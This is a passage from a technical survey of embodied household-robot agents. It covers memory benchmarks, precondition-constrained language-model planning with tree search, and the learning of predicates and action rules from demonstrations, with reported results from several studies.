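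Some of the gain may come from the images that scene memory can return from the history, which the model otherwise saw only as text. However, adding as many past images as would fit in the prompt lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average on a sample of 800 episodes from 36.6% to 26.2%.

### Changes that nobody saw

In the benchmark's episodes about changes, the history always shows the object's new location, but in a home, people also move things while the robot is elsewhere. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces ObsMem, a memory that also records how the robot learned each fact. If Bob says that the laptop is on the sofa, ObsMem stores this as a report and treats it as less reliable than a direct observation. If unseen events could have changed the laptop's location since then, ObsMem marks the location as stale or uncertain. A planner could then send the robot to look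 before relying on it.

Evidence for this part of the design is thin. Removing the records of certainty lowered the score on questions about hidden facts from 0.28 to zero, but there were only six such questions. A larger comparison, with 310 questions about household records covering several days, suggests that finding the right part of the record is much easier than finding the moment when something changed. Mem0, an existing memory system, found a relevant session for 82% of the questions but retrieved only 38% of the specific events that the answers depended on. ObsMem retrieved 54% of those events.

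### Is memory behind 91% of failures?

Liang and colleagues read 100 failed runs by Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B on two parts of EmbodiedBench, an older test, and gave each run one primary error. The four categories they report account for 91% of these failures. The researchers then built their own benchmark around those categories.

Giving each run only one label hides when a failure had several causes, and the categories are broad. An agent that tries a locked drawer twice may have forgotten the first attempt, or it may remember it and have no better idea. The researchers don't report whether a second reader would have chosen the same labels.

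Their later analysis separates these possibilities better. It covers 400 failures by GPT-5.4-mini on the new benchmark, 100 for each kind of memory. Errors in using memory account for 61.3%, and the rest are errors of reasoning or action. In the episodes about locked drawers and similar obstacles, most failures were reasoning errors. The first analysis had counted all failures in that category, 31 of the 91 points, as memory errors.

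An experiment provides stronger evidence than either set of labels. The researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini on the same 800 episodes, varying which parts of the history they included. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| What the model received | Average | Visual details | Changes | Results of actions | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 36.6 | 58.0 | 28.5 | 19.0 | 41.0 |
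| The history without the decisive evidence | 15.2 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 | 14.5 |
| No history | 11.0 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 19.0 | 5.5 |
| Only the decisive fact | 69.1 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 48.0 | 58.0 |

The model failed in 63.4% of episodes when given the full history and in 30.9% when given only the decisive fact. About half of its failures therefore come from not finding the right fact in the history. The proportion could be different for stronger models and for EmbodiedBench, but this result doesn't support a figure as high as 91%.

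The effect varies a great deal between the four kinds. For changes in the home, isolating the decisive fact triples the success rate. For results of actions, the full history did not help GPT-5.4-mini, which solved 19% with or without it. These tasks also leave little room for mistakes, because even a perfect run takes six of the eight permitted actions.

### Household tasks with nine goals

A morning's housework takes many more than eight actions. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo et al., May 2026) introduced LongAct, a benchmark of 300 tasks with an average of nine goals each. An agent might be told to set up a study area with a laptop and a mug of pens on the bedroom desk, a cup of coffee and the lamp switched on. It has to explore a simulated home with several rooms to find these things.

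LongAct leaves out the physical difficulty of grasping and opening objects. The agent chooses actions such as "pick", "open" or "move ahead", and the simulator carries them out. The simulator also supplies distances and outlines of the objects in view, so the agent doesn't have to work these out from a plain image.

Zhu and colleagues say the tasks take people more than 500 steps and agents more than 2,000. In their results, a human tester took 376 movement steps and about 57 actions on objects. Most steps are therefore quarter-metre moves or turns, and the symbolic horizon is closer to 57 steps than to 500. That is still several times as long as the plans in *Embodied Agent Interface*.

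A checklist gives the correct final state of every relevant object. The table shows the percentage of objects that ended in their correct state and the percentage of tasks in which all of them did.

| Agent | Objects right | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 92.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5 with HoloMind | 59.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with HoloMind | 51.2 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5-mini with HoloMind | 38.4 | 9.0 |
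| Qwen3-VL-8B with HoloMind | 24.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B alone | 6.1 | 0.0 |

HoloMind, the researchers' own agent, has a high-level planner that divides the task into goals and records which goals depend on others. For each goal, a low-level planner lists the objects it needs and looks them up in a spatial memory, which combines a 3D map with several images of each object. If the memory returns several candidates, such as three mugs, the VLM compares their images with the description. If it returns none, the agent searches likely places. A second memory records past actions and lessons, for instance that the robot can hold only one object. A critic monitors the whole process and can approve a step or request an adjustment or a new plan.

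Removing the critic from the Qwen3-VL-32B version reduced the share of objects it got right from 51.2% to 29.2% and raised the number of actions on objects from 29 to 222. The critic in the Barcelona study didn't help, but it couldn't query the state, whereas HoloMind's critic receives the result of each action. Without the high-level planner, the share fell to 32.6%. Removing the memory of past actions left the share almost unchanged, at 51.3%, but the robot travelled about 30% farther.

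Zhu and colleagues didn't test HoloMind without its spatial memory, so the results don't show how much remembering locations contributed. HoloMind also has ready-made skills for moving around and handling objects, which may explain part of its large advantage over the VLM alone.

The failures in LongAct look very different from those Liang and colleagues describe. A language model sorted 301 incorrect checklist items by cause and attributed 46.3% to execution, 27.7% to planning and 26.0% to memory. The object was absent from the agent's memory in only 4% of cases. More often, the memory contained the object, but the agent failed to retrieve it or picked the wrong one.

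The disagreement with the 91% figure comes partly from different definitions. Repeating a failed grasp is an execution error under one scheme and a memory error under the other. The tests also differ, and neither set of labels comes with a check by independent readers.

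## Enforcing preconditions while the model plans

Scale-Plan can identify the objects a task needs, but its language model can still write a step that has a robot put a plunger in a closed cabinet. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, which Albinhassan and colleagues posted in August 2026, describes a system that cannot write such a step if its action model and its record of the home are correct. First, a VLM explores the home and gathers the facts relevant to the task. A language model then writes a plan from those facts while a program blocks every word that would lead to an action whose preconditions are not met.

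### Two earlier combinations

Google's SayCan was an early attempt to combine a language model with knowledge of what a robot can do. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a kitchen robot 551 skills, such as "pick up the sponge". At each step, a language model estimated how likely each skill was to be a useful next step. A learned value function estimated from the camera image how likely the robot was to succeed at it. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product:

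P(useful | instruction) × P(success | current scene)

Suppose the language model gives "put down the sponge" 0.6 and "pick up the sponge" 0.2, but the gripper is empty, so the success estimates are 0.1 and 0.8. The products are 0.06 and 0.16, so the robot picks up the sponge.

In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions and completed 74%. Without the success estimates, it chose correctly for 67%. The estimates make SayCan less likely to choose an impossible skill, but they don't rule it out. The robot will still try one if the language model gives it a high enough probability or the value function overestimates its chance of success. Ahn and colleagues traced 35% of the errors to the success estimates and the rest to the language model.

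A year later, *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) left the choice of actions to a classical planner, Fast Downward. A person writes the PDDL domain file once. GPT-4 writes the task file from an English description of the task and one worked example. Fast Downward then finds a plan, which GPT-4 translates into English. This method solved 90% of 20 Blocksworld tasks, compared with 30% when GPT-4 wrote the plans itself with a worked example.

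LLM+P never produces a plan that breaks the rules in the domain file, but its success depends on the translation. Without the worked example, it solved no tasks in any of seven domains. With the example, most failures came from faulty task files. In Floortile, for instance, GPT-4 left out connections between tiles, so the planner found no plan. LLM+P also failed on all of SIMMER's recipes. Once GPT-4 has written the task file, its knowledge of how people do chores doesn't affect which actions the planner chooses.

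Albinhassan and colleagues let the language model propose every action, as in SayCan, but enforce the preconditions strictly, as a classical planner does.

### Exploring before planning

One sample task is to put a wineglass in the dishwasher. The first prompt lists the two kinds of object to find and instructs the VLM not to plan the chore yet. At each step, the VLM receives an image, the facts established so far, its earlier moves and a list of possible next moves. It can go to something, open or close it, look around or finish. It returns one move and any new facts it infers from the image.

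An ordinary program, the exploration controller, decides which of these facts to record. It adds the effects of a move only if the move succeeded. It records that an object is in or on something only if views from several positions support this or a physical test confirms it, such as picking up the glass and putting it back. The VLM's expectation that glasses are usually in cupboards can lead the robot to open a cupboard, but the controller does not count that expectation as evidence that a glass is there.

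Exploration ends when the controller has the facts it needs, the VLM chooses to finish or the robot runs out of moves. The result is a short starting state, which in the sample task includes

on(wineglass, kitchentable), closed(dishwasher), handempty

and a list that links each name to one particular object in the simulator. From then on, the system treats this state as certain. It does not plan for the possibility that the glass is somewhere else.

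### Blocking words that lead nowhere

A language model writes an action one token at a time, choosing each token according to a probability. In phase two, a program changes these probabilities. Let s be the current state, u the part of the action already written and v a possible next token. The allowed tokens are

C(s, u) = {v : u followed by v begins, or completes, an action applicable in s}

The program sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one:

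p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(w), summed over all w in C(s, u), if v is in C(s, u)

p′(v) = 0 otherwise

In the example kitchen from the start of the report, the fridge and microwave are closed, the apple is in the fridge and the bowl is on the counter. Only three actions are applicable: open fridge, open microwave and pick-up bowl. Suppose each word is one token and the model assigns a high probability to picking up the apple.

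| First word | Model's probability | Begins an applicable action? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | 60% | No, the fridge is closed | 0% |
| open | 30% | Yes | 86% |
| pick-up | 5% | Yes | 14% |
| anything else | 5% | No | 0% |

If the model writes "open", the next word can only be "fridge" or "microwave". If it then writes "fridge", the program applies the action's effects, replacing closed(fridge) with open(fridge), and recomputes the applicable actions. "Take" is now allowed, and the only thing the model can take is the apple.

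Here the allowed words depend on the state, so the model can write "take apple fridge" only when the fridge is open. A fixed grammar could force the model to write well-formed actions, but it would allow this one even when the fridge was closed.

The mask doesn't check whether an action is useful. A model that opened and closed the fridge forever would never break a rule.

### Searching among the permitted actions

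The system uses Monte Carlo tree search to find a plan that reaches the goal. This method builds a tree of partial plans by repeatedly extending a promising one, scoring the result and passing the score back to the choices that led there. The action model computes the state after each action, so the system can compare many plans without moving the robot.

A finished plan gets a fixed reward if it reaches the goal. Otherwise its score is

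−h − λ × (number of actions)

where h is an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal and λ is a small penalty for length. The estimate h comes from standard planning heuristics, so nobody has to train a model to judge plans.

At each branch, the search takes the allowed token with the highest value of

Q + c × p′ × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the token's score so far, p′ its probability after masking, N the number of visits to the branch, n the number of times the search has tried this token, and c a constant. The second term favours words that the language model considers likely, but it shrinks as the search tries them. Suppose the first nine visits in the kitchen all led to "open". Its bonus is then c × 0.86 × 3/10 = 0.26c, while the untried "pick-up" has a bonus of c × 0.14 × 3/1 = 0.42c. The search tries "pick-up" next unless "open" has a sufficiently better score. An early preference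 of the model therefore doesn't settle the plan, as it would if the agent simply took the most likely action at each step.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Every plan the system writes is executable under its action model. The mask allows only actions that are applicable in the current state, so the first action is applicable in the starting state. The program then computes the next state exactly, so the same holds for every later action.

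For the plan to work in the home as well, two conditions must hold:

- **The action model is correct.** If it lacks a precondition, the mask may allow an action that fails in the home.
- **The object identification is correct.** Each name must refer to the right object, and the recorded facts that the plan relies on must be true. If the dishwasher is already open, a plan that starts by opening it fails.

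The guarantee doesn't cover reaching the goal. With unlimited time, the search would almost certainly find a plan if its tree contained one, but the system stops after 250 seconds.

The robot also carries out the finished plan without looking again. This works if each action has exactly the predicted effect. If a glass slipped from the gripper, the robot would continue as if it still held the glass.

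### Results on VirtualHome and ALFWorld

The VirtualHome test has 200 tasks, such as putting things in the fridge or preparing food. Albinhassan and colleagues used the visual version of ALFWorld rather than the text version. Its 134 episodes include finding an object and placing it somewhere, sometimes after washing, heating or cooling it. ALFWorld requires more searching than VirtualHome, and more of its objects are behind closed doors. In both tests, the agent sees only what a camera at its position would show.

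The comparison models chose one action at a time from the current image, without the two phases, and received feedback after each action on whether it had succeeded. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| System | Model | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two phases | Qwen3.5-4B | 94.5 | 90.3 |
| Two phases | Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5 | 97.8 |
| Two phases | Qwen3.5-27B | 99.0 | 95.5 |
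| Direct | Qwen3.5-4B | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Direct | Qwen3.5-27B | 62.5 | 26.9 |
| Direct | Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 50.8 |
| Direct | RoboBrain2.0-32B, a model built for robots | 27.0 | 9.7 |

The 4-billion-parameter model with two phases far outperformed a direct model nearly seven times its size. Its small lead over Gemini 3 Flash on VirtualHome could be due to chance, but its lead on ALFWorld could not. The 27B system gave its model about four images per ALFWorld episode, compared with 23 for Gemini 3 Flash.

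The direct Qwen models had to answer in at most 128 tokens, without written reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. More reasoning did not help Gemini 3 Flash much, though. At its high reasoning setting, it averaged 87.2% on VirtualHome and 55.0% on ALFWorld over three runs. Much stronger models are now available, and these figures don't show how well they would do acting directly.

The tasks are also short. The 27B system's successful plans averaged 6.4 actions on VirtualHome and 8.0 on ALFWorld, where the longest successful plan had 30.

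Most of the two-phase system's failures came from exploration. Averaged over the three model sizes, it failed to obtain a correct starting state in 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. It had a usable state but still missed the goal in only 1% of ALFWorld tasks. Exploration typically failed because a small object blended into its background, such as a fork on a tabletop, or because the search ended before the robot had found the object.

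### Constraints and search need each other

Albinhassan and colleagues also switched off the constraints and the search separately, giving each version the same starting states from phase one. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Phase two | ALFWorld, 4B | ALFWorld, 27B | VirtualHome, 4B | VirtualHome, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.4 | 15.4 | 66.0 | 61.0 |
| Constraints only | 24.0 | 32.3 | 84.0 | 98.5 |
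| Search only | 4.8 | 29.2 | 78.0 | 99.0 |
| Both | 90.3 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 99.0 |

On ALFWorld, constraints alone add 17 points for the 27B model and search alone adds 14, but together they add 80. With constraints only, the model writes executable plans but cannot undo a choice that leads away from the goal. With search only, the system spends much of its time on actions that the robot cannot carry out. Each action takes several tokens, so an eight-action plan is dozens of tokens long and the number of possible continuations is very large. The search-only result of 29.2% partly reflects the 250-second limit, and a longer search might do better.

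On VirtualHome, the plans are so short that either part was nearly enough for the 27B model.

Reasoning at length before writing a plan did not make up for the lack of constraints and search. The 27B model solved 16.9% of the ALFWorld tasks this way. However, some of the mask's advantage may come from information that the unconstrained model never received. The mask uses the complete rules, while the sample VirtualHome prompt describes each action in one line, such as "hold a nearby object". The prompt lists `handempty` in the starting state, but no action description mentions a free hand.

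### How much the language model contributes

The ablation does not show how much the language model contributes to phase two. The search's distance estimate includes a "remaining plan cost" from Fast Downward, a classical planner. If Fast Downward obtains that cost by finding a plan, it has already solved the task that the language model is working on. Running a classical planner alone on the same starting states would show how much the model adds, but Albinhassan and colleagues report no such test.

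A related system does have a version without a language model. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied constraints to two of the four abilities in *Embodied Agent Interface*, where the model receives the scene as text. Its mask is stricter than the one above because it also blocks an action if no sequence within a limit of 40 actions could then reach the goal. A lookahead term also raises the probability of tokens that leave more ways, or more likely ways, to finish the plan.

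Tracking every combination of partly written action and household state would have taken 107 terabytes of memory for a typical task. Meta-Ctrl therefore checks spelling token by token and preconditions action by action, which takes 1.6 gigabytes.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024.

| Method | VirtualHome, actions | VirtualHome, subgoals | BEHAVIOR, actions | BEHAVIOR, subgoals |
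|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.3 | 48.8 | 10 | 22 |
| With a mask for correct format only | 1.4 | 0.0 | 12 | 19 |
| With the full mask | 81.7 | 88.7 | 33 | 38 |
| With the full mask and lookahead | 90.4 | 89.9 | 34 | 36 |
| Search under the same rules, no language model | 83.8 | 72.5 | 31 | 52 |

The rules account for most of the improvement. On VirtualHome action sequences, a simple search with no language model solved 83.8% of the tasks, and adding the language model with lookahead raised that by about seven points. On VirtualHome subgoals it added 17 points, which Yidou-Weng and colleagues attribute to the model's common-sense choices of objects and order. But on BEHAVIOR subgoals, the search did much better without the language model. The rules may also account for most of the improvement in Albinhassan and colleagues' system, since its 4B and 27B models differ greatly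 without constraints and search but only slightly with both.

Executability can be a poor measure of whether a plan works. With the format-only mask on VirtualHome, 97.3% of action sequences ran without error, but only 1.4% reached the goal. The model tended to write the shortest well-formed plan, which did nothing useful.

A classical planner would not necessarily have been better. Given the benchmark's own PDDL domain, Fast Downward found a plan for nearly every task, but only 47.2% of the VirtualHome tasks succeeded in the simulator. Yidou-Weng and colleagues attribute the failures to mismatches between the PDDL description and the simulated home.

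Meta-Ctrl also ran on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts at each of three tasks. All 60 plans were valid, and the arm completed the task in 51 attempts. Four attempts failed because of perception errors and five because of errors in physical movement. Llama 3 8B without constraints succeeded in two attempts.

### Why reading facts worked here

In ViPlan's household tasks, having the VLM read facts for a planner solved only 5% of the tasks, far fewer than letting the VLM choose the actions. Albinhassan and colleagues got the opposite result, plausibly because of how their system gathers facts.

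Enforcing preconditions during planning requires far fewer facts than ViPlan does. ViPlan's VLM judges every visible fact, even those irrelevant to the goal, while the starting state of the sample wineglass task has only six facts. If a VLM is 98% accurate per answer and its errors are independent, the chance that all its answers are right is 82% for ten answers and 9% for the 120 that a ViPlan episode can require.

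When the system is uncertain, its exploration controller can also move the camera or handle the object to get better evidence, whereas ViPlan's VLM has to answer from its current view. After exploration, the action model tracks what has changed, so a later misreading cannot stop a good plan the way it can in ViPlan.

But Merler and colleagues also used a different simulator (iGibson), different tasks and mostly older models. The models' age is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since GPT-5.2 did no better at reading facts there. The predicates probably matter more. ViPlan's VLMs had to judge what was "reachable" under rules that are hard to infer from an image, whereas the plan in the wineglass example includes a walk to each object.

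ViPlan's simulator also places objects at random within an allowed area, which occasionally makes an action fail. Rereading the scene can reveal such failures, which a system would miss if it carried out its whole plan without rechecking the scene.

No experiment distinguishes between these explanations, and the reported ablations change only phase two. A direct test would keep Albinhassan and colleagues' simulators and models but either have the VLM judge every visible fact or accept its first answer without a second view. For now, selective fact-gathering is a likely but unproven cause of the difference.

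### What people had to supply

The models needed no special training, but people provided a good deal of knowledge about the tasks:

- **The action model.** Each simulator needs a PDDL domain with the preconditions and effects of every action, along with fixed facts about the kinds of objects.
- **The exploration controller.** It keeps track of where the robot has looked, offers sensible next moves, applies the rules of evidence and determines when the facts are sufficient. The direct models had no such help, so their lower scores don't measure the value of phase two alone.
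- **The formal goals.** A program derives them from the benchmarks' own symbolic annotations. The system therefore never has to work out which facts would satisfy a request such as "wash clothes", although interpreting goals was the weakest ability on VirtualHome in the 2025 competition.

The simulators also turn an action such as "grab wineglass" into movement, which a real robot would have to manage itself.

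Outside a simulator, writing the action model can be the hardest part. In Meta-Ctrl's tests on BEHAVIOR, the task prompts contained only 24% of the preconditions that the rules needed, compared with 82% on VirtualHome. Yidou-Weng and colleagues filled the gaps using a public catalogue of objects and a few general rules, but the resulting constraints rejected 17% of the benchmark's own correct plans. Strict enforcement makes such errors serious, because the language model cannot override a wrong rule even when it would have chosen the right action.

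A system can also learn its checks from past failures. In *Aligning Progress and Feasibility*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model study failed actions from 50 practice tasks and write Python functions to detect the same mistakes. They discarded any function that would have blocked an action that had worked. The remaining functions check each proposed action before the agent takes it. If they detect a mistake, they return an explanation so that the model can revise the action. This method doesn't need a complete action model, but it can't guarantee that it will catch every invalid action, because the functions cover only the kinds of failure that occurred in the practice tasks.

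### Letting the model write the heuristic

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (NeurIPS 2025), Corrêa and colleagues use a language model to write a heuristic instead of a plan. The heuristic is a function that estimates how many actions remain before the goal, and a classical planner uses it to decide which states to explore first.

For each domain, the model receives the PDDL domain file, two training tasks and examples of heuristics for other domains. It writes 25 candidate heuristics in Python. A program tries each one on a set of training tasks and keeps the one that solves the most tasks. The planner then uses this heuristic for every new task in the domain, without calling the language model again.

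DeepSeek R1's function for Blocksworld looks at each block named in the goal. If the block is in the wrong place, the function adds

1 + 2 × (number of blocks on top of it)

to the estimate. A misplaced block under three others thus adds seven. The estimate can be too high, so the planner may return a plan that is longer than necessary, but every plan it returns is valid. The planner itself checks the preconditions, and a poor heuristic can only make the search slower or cause it to run out of time.

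Corrêa and colleagues tested the heuristics on 720 tasks from eight domains, most of them much larger than the training tasks.

| Source of the heuristic | Planner | Tasks solved, of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| FF, a standard general-purpose heuristic | Pyperplan, written in Python | 243 |
| The best of six general-purpose heuristics | Fast Downward, written in C++ | 324 |
| Statistical learning from training tasks | Fast Downward | 371 |
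| DeepSeek R1 | Pyperplan | 373 |

DeepSeek R1's heuristics solved the most tasks, even though they ran in Pyperplan, a slow teaching program, and were compared with heuristics in Fast Downward, which is highly optimised. Much of the lead came from Spanner, where R1's heuristics solved 70 of 90 tasks and every general-purpose heuristic solved 30. In Floortile they solved only 4, compared with 14 for the best general-purpose heuristic. All the experiments together, including those with four other language models, cost about $7.

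This arrangement uses the language model only once per domain, whereas Albinhassan and colleagues' system uses it throughout the search for every plan. But the planner must start with a complete and correct list of facts, so a household robot would still need something like phase one. A general-purpose heuristic would probably be enough for plans of about eight actions. A model-written heuristic would be more useful for chores with many more objects and steps.

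## Learning predicates and preconditions from experience

Albinhassan and colleagues' system could block impossible actions because people had written its predicates and action model. Two other systems try to learn these. pix2pred, by a group at MIT, Princeton and Cambridge, infers predicates and rules from a few demonstrations and passes them to a classical planner. OCM (Object-Centric Environment Modeling), a language-model agent, describes objects and their behaviour in Python code and revises the code after each task.

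### Three openings of a fridge

Suppose a robot in the example kitchen doesn't know what opening the fridge requires, but has a record of three times someone opened it. The table shows which facts held just before each opening.

| Fact | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed(fridge) | true | true | true |
| handempty | true | true | true |
| light-on | true | true | false |
| on-counter(bowl) | true | false | true |

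A simple way to learn the preconditions is to keep the facts that held every time. If Fᵢ is the set of facts that were true before opening i, the learned preconditions after k openings are

F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₖ

After the second opening, the bowl's position is no longer a candidate precondition, but light-on still is, because nobody has yet opened the fridge with the light off. The third opening rules out light-on and leaves the correct preconditions, closed(fridge) and handempty. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) uses the same reasoning that a fact cannot be a precondition if the action has worked while that fact was false.

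If the records are correct, this method errs in only one direction. A true precondition held every time, so it always survives, and any mistake is a superfluous condition. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) proves this for rules with variables. Its algorithm starts with every possible precondition and deletes those that an observation contradicts. As long as each variable in an action stands for a different object, the result satisfies

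pre*(a) ⊆ pre(a) and eff(a) ⊆ eff*(a)

where pre* and eff* are the action's real preconditions and effects. A plan that works under the learned rules therefore also works in reality.

Because of this caution, a robot whose rule for opening the fridge requires the light to be on will never try it in the dark, so it will never make the observation that would correct the rule. To get that observation, the robot has to experiment or someone else has to open the fridge in the dark.

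Failed actions can show that a learned condition is a real precondition, which successful actions alone cannot do. If the robot fails to open a closed fridge when the light is on and its gripper is holding a bowl, handempty is the only one of the three learned conditions that was false, so it must be a real precondition. The intersection rule ignores failures.

### Inventing "cooked"

*Predicate Invention from Pixels via Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how pix2pred applies this rule to images. The journal version is *From Pixels to Predicates* (2026).

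Each demonstration given to pix2pred is a series of images, labelled with the skill used between one image and the next, such as picking up a patty or cooking it. People also supply the skills themselves, the types and names of the objects, and enough predicates to state the goals. pix2pred has to find the other predicates a planner needs.

In one set of burger-making tasks, four of the five supplied predicates describe which object is on which, which objects are on the ground, which have nothing on top, and what the robot is holding. The fifth is true when a cooked patty is above a bottom bun. Cooking a patty on the grill changes none of them. A planner limited to these predicates would leave out cooking and predict that placing a raw patty on a bun meets the goal, because every patty placed there in the demonstrations met it.

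pix2pred fills this gap in five stages:

1. **Propose.** A VLM looks at each demonstration and lists facts that might matter, such as cooked(patty1), along with synonyms and opposites. A program replaces the object names with variables. It also adds candidates based on measurements, such as whether the gripper's opening is below a certain width.
2. **Label.** The VLM judges whether each proposed fact is true, false or unknown at every point in the demonstrations. It sees the images before and after each skill, describes what changed, and then double-checks its answers.
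3. **Select.** A search picks a small set of useful predicates.
4. **Learn the rules.** A program works out each skill's preconditions and effects in terms of these predicates.
5. **Plan.** In a new task, the VLM judges the selected visual predicates from the robot's images, and a classical planner finds a sequence of skills.

Selection and rule learning work together. To score a set of predicates Ψ, the program learns rules from it and measures how efficiently a planner solves the training tasks with them. The score J(Ψ) is lower when the planner's plans match the demonstrations more closely. The search starts with none of the candidates and repeatedly adds the one that gives the lowest score,

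ψ* = arg min J(Ψ ∪ {ψ})

until the improvement falls below a threshold.

To put a patty on a bun, a planner without the predicate `cooked` would propose two actions, pick up and place, while the demonstrator used five: pick up, place on the grill, cook, pick up, place on the bun. Adding `cooked` makes the five-action plan the shortest, which improves the score. Near-synonyms such as `grilled` would have the same effect, and the search favours whichever the VLM labels most reliably.

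The search is slow because computing a single score can take many seconds, and choosing three predicates from 100 candidates requires 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 = 394 scores, including a last round that finds nothing worth adding. In the two real-robot tasks, the VLM sometimes proposed more than 1,000 facts, so Athalye and colleagues limited it to 25 per demonstration.

### Learning from unreliable labels

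To learn the rules, pix2pred groups the uses of a skill that had the same effects, then intersects the sets of facts that held before each use. A strict intersection would delete a true precondition after a single wrong label, so in simulation pix2pred keeps any fact that held before at least 80% of the uses in a group.

If the VLM labels a true precondition correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, a strict intersection over ten observations keeps that precondition with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The 80% rule keeps it about 99% of the time.

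However, the looser rule also keeps preconditions that were only coincidences. If the light was on for nine of ten fridge openings, light-on remains a precondition, even though the tenth opening disproved it. Two more openings in the dark would remove it, because the share of openings with the light on would fall to 9/12, or 75%.

A wrong label can also make an action seem to have an unusual effect, which puts it in a group of its own. pix2pred discards groups that contain less than 5% of a skill's uses, but this removes a lone mislabelled case only if the skill appears more than 20 times. The real-robot experiments used a strict intersection and discarded groups below 40%.

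### Longer tasks than the demonstrations

The simulated tests required the robot to go beyond what it had been shown.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 3, each boiling a kettle on one burner | Use a different burner |
| Bigger Burger | 12, with one-patty burgers or two stacked patties | Two patties in a burger, sometimes with a second burger |
| More Burger Stacks | 12, eleven of them with a single burger | Five or six open burgers |
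| Combo Burger | 12, none with cooked patty and lettuce together | Two burgers with both, sometimes with a third burger |
| Coffee | 5, four of them with a single cup | Fill three cups |

A demonstration of one burger has about seven actions, while test plans have up to 30. The main comparison was with ViLa, in which the vision-language model writes the plan itself. ViLa's prompt included the demonstrations, and both methods used GPT-4o.

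pix2pred did better than the earlier methods in every set except Kitchen, where ViLa performed about as well. Kitchen plans have only two actions, and repeating the demonstration is enough to succeed. ViLa's success fell sharply on burger tasks of 15 or more actions.

About half of the burger tests began with the robot holding something, which never happened in the demonstrations. ViLa tried to pick up another object without first putting down the one in its gripper. pix2pred had learned a predicate for an empty hand, and the planner could infer from the rules that putting the object down would free the gripper.

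Success depended on which predicates pix2pred used. It failed entirely when it used every candidate. When the VLM chose the predicates directly, it picked useful ones such as `cooked` and `chopped` but also redundant or inconsistently labelled ones such as `raw` and `available`, and pix2pred succeeded less often.

Athalye and colleagues also tested pix2pred on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. The robot learned to clear and wipe a table from six demonstrations and to operate a juicer from ten, all photographed from the viewpoint of a person doing the task. The results table shows how many plans out of three were correct. Both methods used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the VLM.

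| Test | Cleanup, pix2pred | Cleanup, ViLa | Juice, pix2pred | Juice, ViLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New surroundings | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| More objects | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| First new goal | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second new goal | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total, of 15 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 5 |

Each test had only three attempts, so the individual rows are weak evidence, but the totals of 25 and 16 out of 30 agree with the simulations. On the new goals, pix2pred produced nine correct plans out of 12 and ViLa produced three. In one of these tasks, the eraser was in a narrow bin, so the robot had to tip it out before wiping the table. Both VLMs are old, and a current model might plan much better from the same demonstrations.

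All of pix2pred's failures on the robot, and most of those in simulation, came from the VLM misreading a predicate in a new image, as in ViPlan, rather than from the learned rules. In the juice tasks, the VLM couldn't tell whether a cup was under the correct valve, regardless of the predicate's name. The researchers had to mark and label the two areas on the table before the system could learn reasonable rules.

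*ExoPredicator* (2025) avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent already has every object feature it needs. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes the predicates and writes each one as a Python function of those features.

### Accidents that survive

The rules published in *From Pixels to Predicates* contain several accidental preconditions. For example, the juicer runs only if the cup that catches the waste is plastic, presumably because all the cups in the demonstrations were plastic. In a kitchen with only steel cups, the planner would find no way to make juice.

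A rule can depend on very few examples. Only one of the five coffee demonstrations had a second cup, and one published set of rules has a separate rule for pouring into it. That rule's nine preconditions include that another cup has just received coffee, but not that there is coffee in the jug. With only one example to intersect, every fact about the objects involved that happened to be true stays in the preconditions.

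Other accidental preconditions are harmless. In the burger tasks, the robot can put a top bun on a patty only if the patty is cooked. It could physically cover a raw one, but no test requires it to. Learning from successful demonstrations could also capture precautions that a physical action model leaves out. If every demonstrator placed lettuce on a clean board, and the system had a predicate for a clean board, the same intersection that produces the plastic-cup rule would make cleanliness a precondition. This would prevent the cross-contamination that SIMMER found in many plans.

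### Writing the rules as code

*Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes OCM, which learns from its own attempts in text environments instead of from demonstrations. OCM keeps two collections of Python code. The first, object knowledge, contains classes that describe things, their states and what they can do. The second, procedure knowledge, contains short programs that record useful ways of acting, and every procedure must use the object classes.

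For example, in PlanCraft, a test based on Minecraft's crafting system, the agent must make pink glazed terracotta from terracotta and pink dye. It succeeds by putting the dye in the centre of the crafting grid and terracotta in every other slot, then smelting the result. Afterwards, it writes a class for pink terracotta with the exact recipe and a function that checks whether the grid matches it. A second class records that smelting pink terracotta produces the glazed kind. The procedure for crafting pink terracotta uses the recipe to find missing or misplaced items.

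The agent repeats four steps for each task:

1. **Act.** The agent sees the names of the available classes and procedures, and can read the code of any that seem relevant. It uses the code as advice and chooses each action itself.
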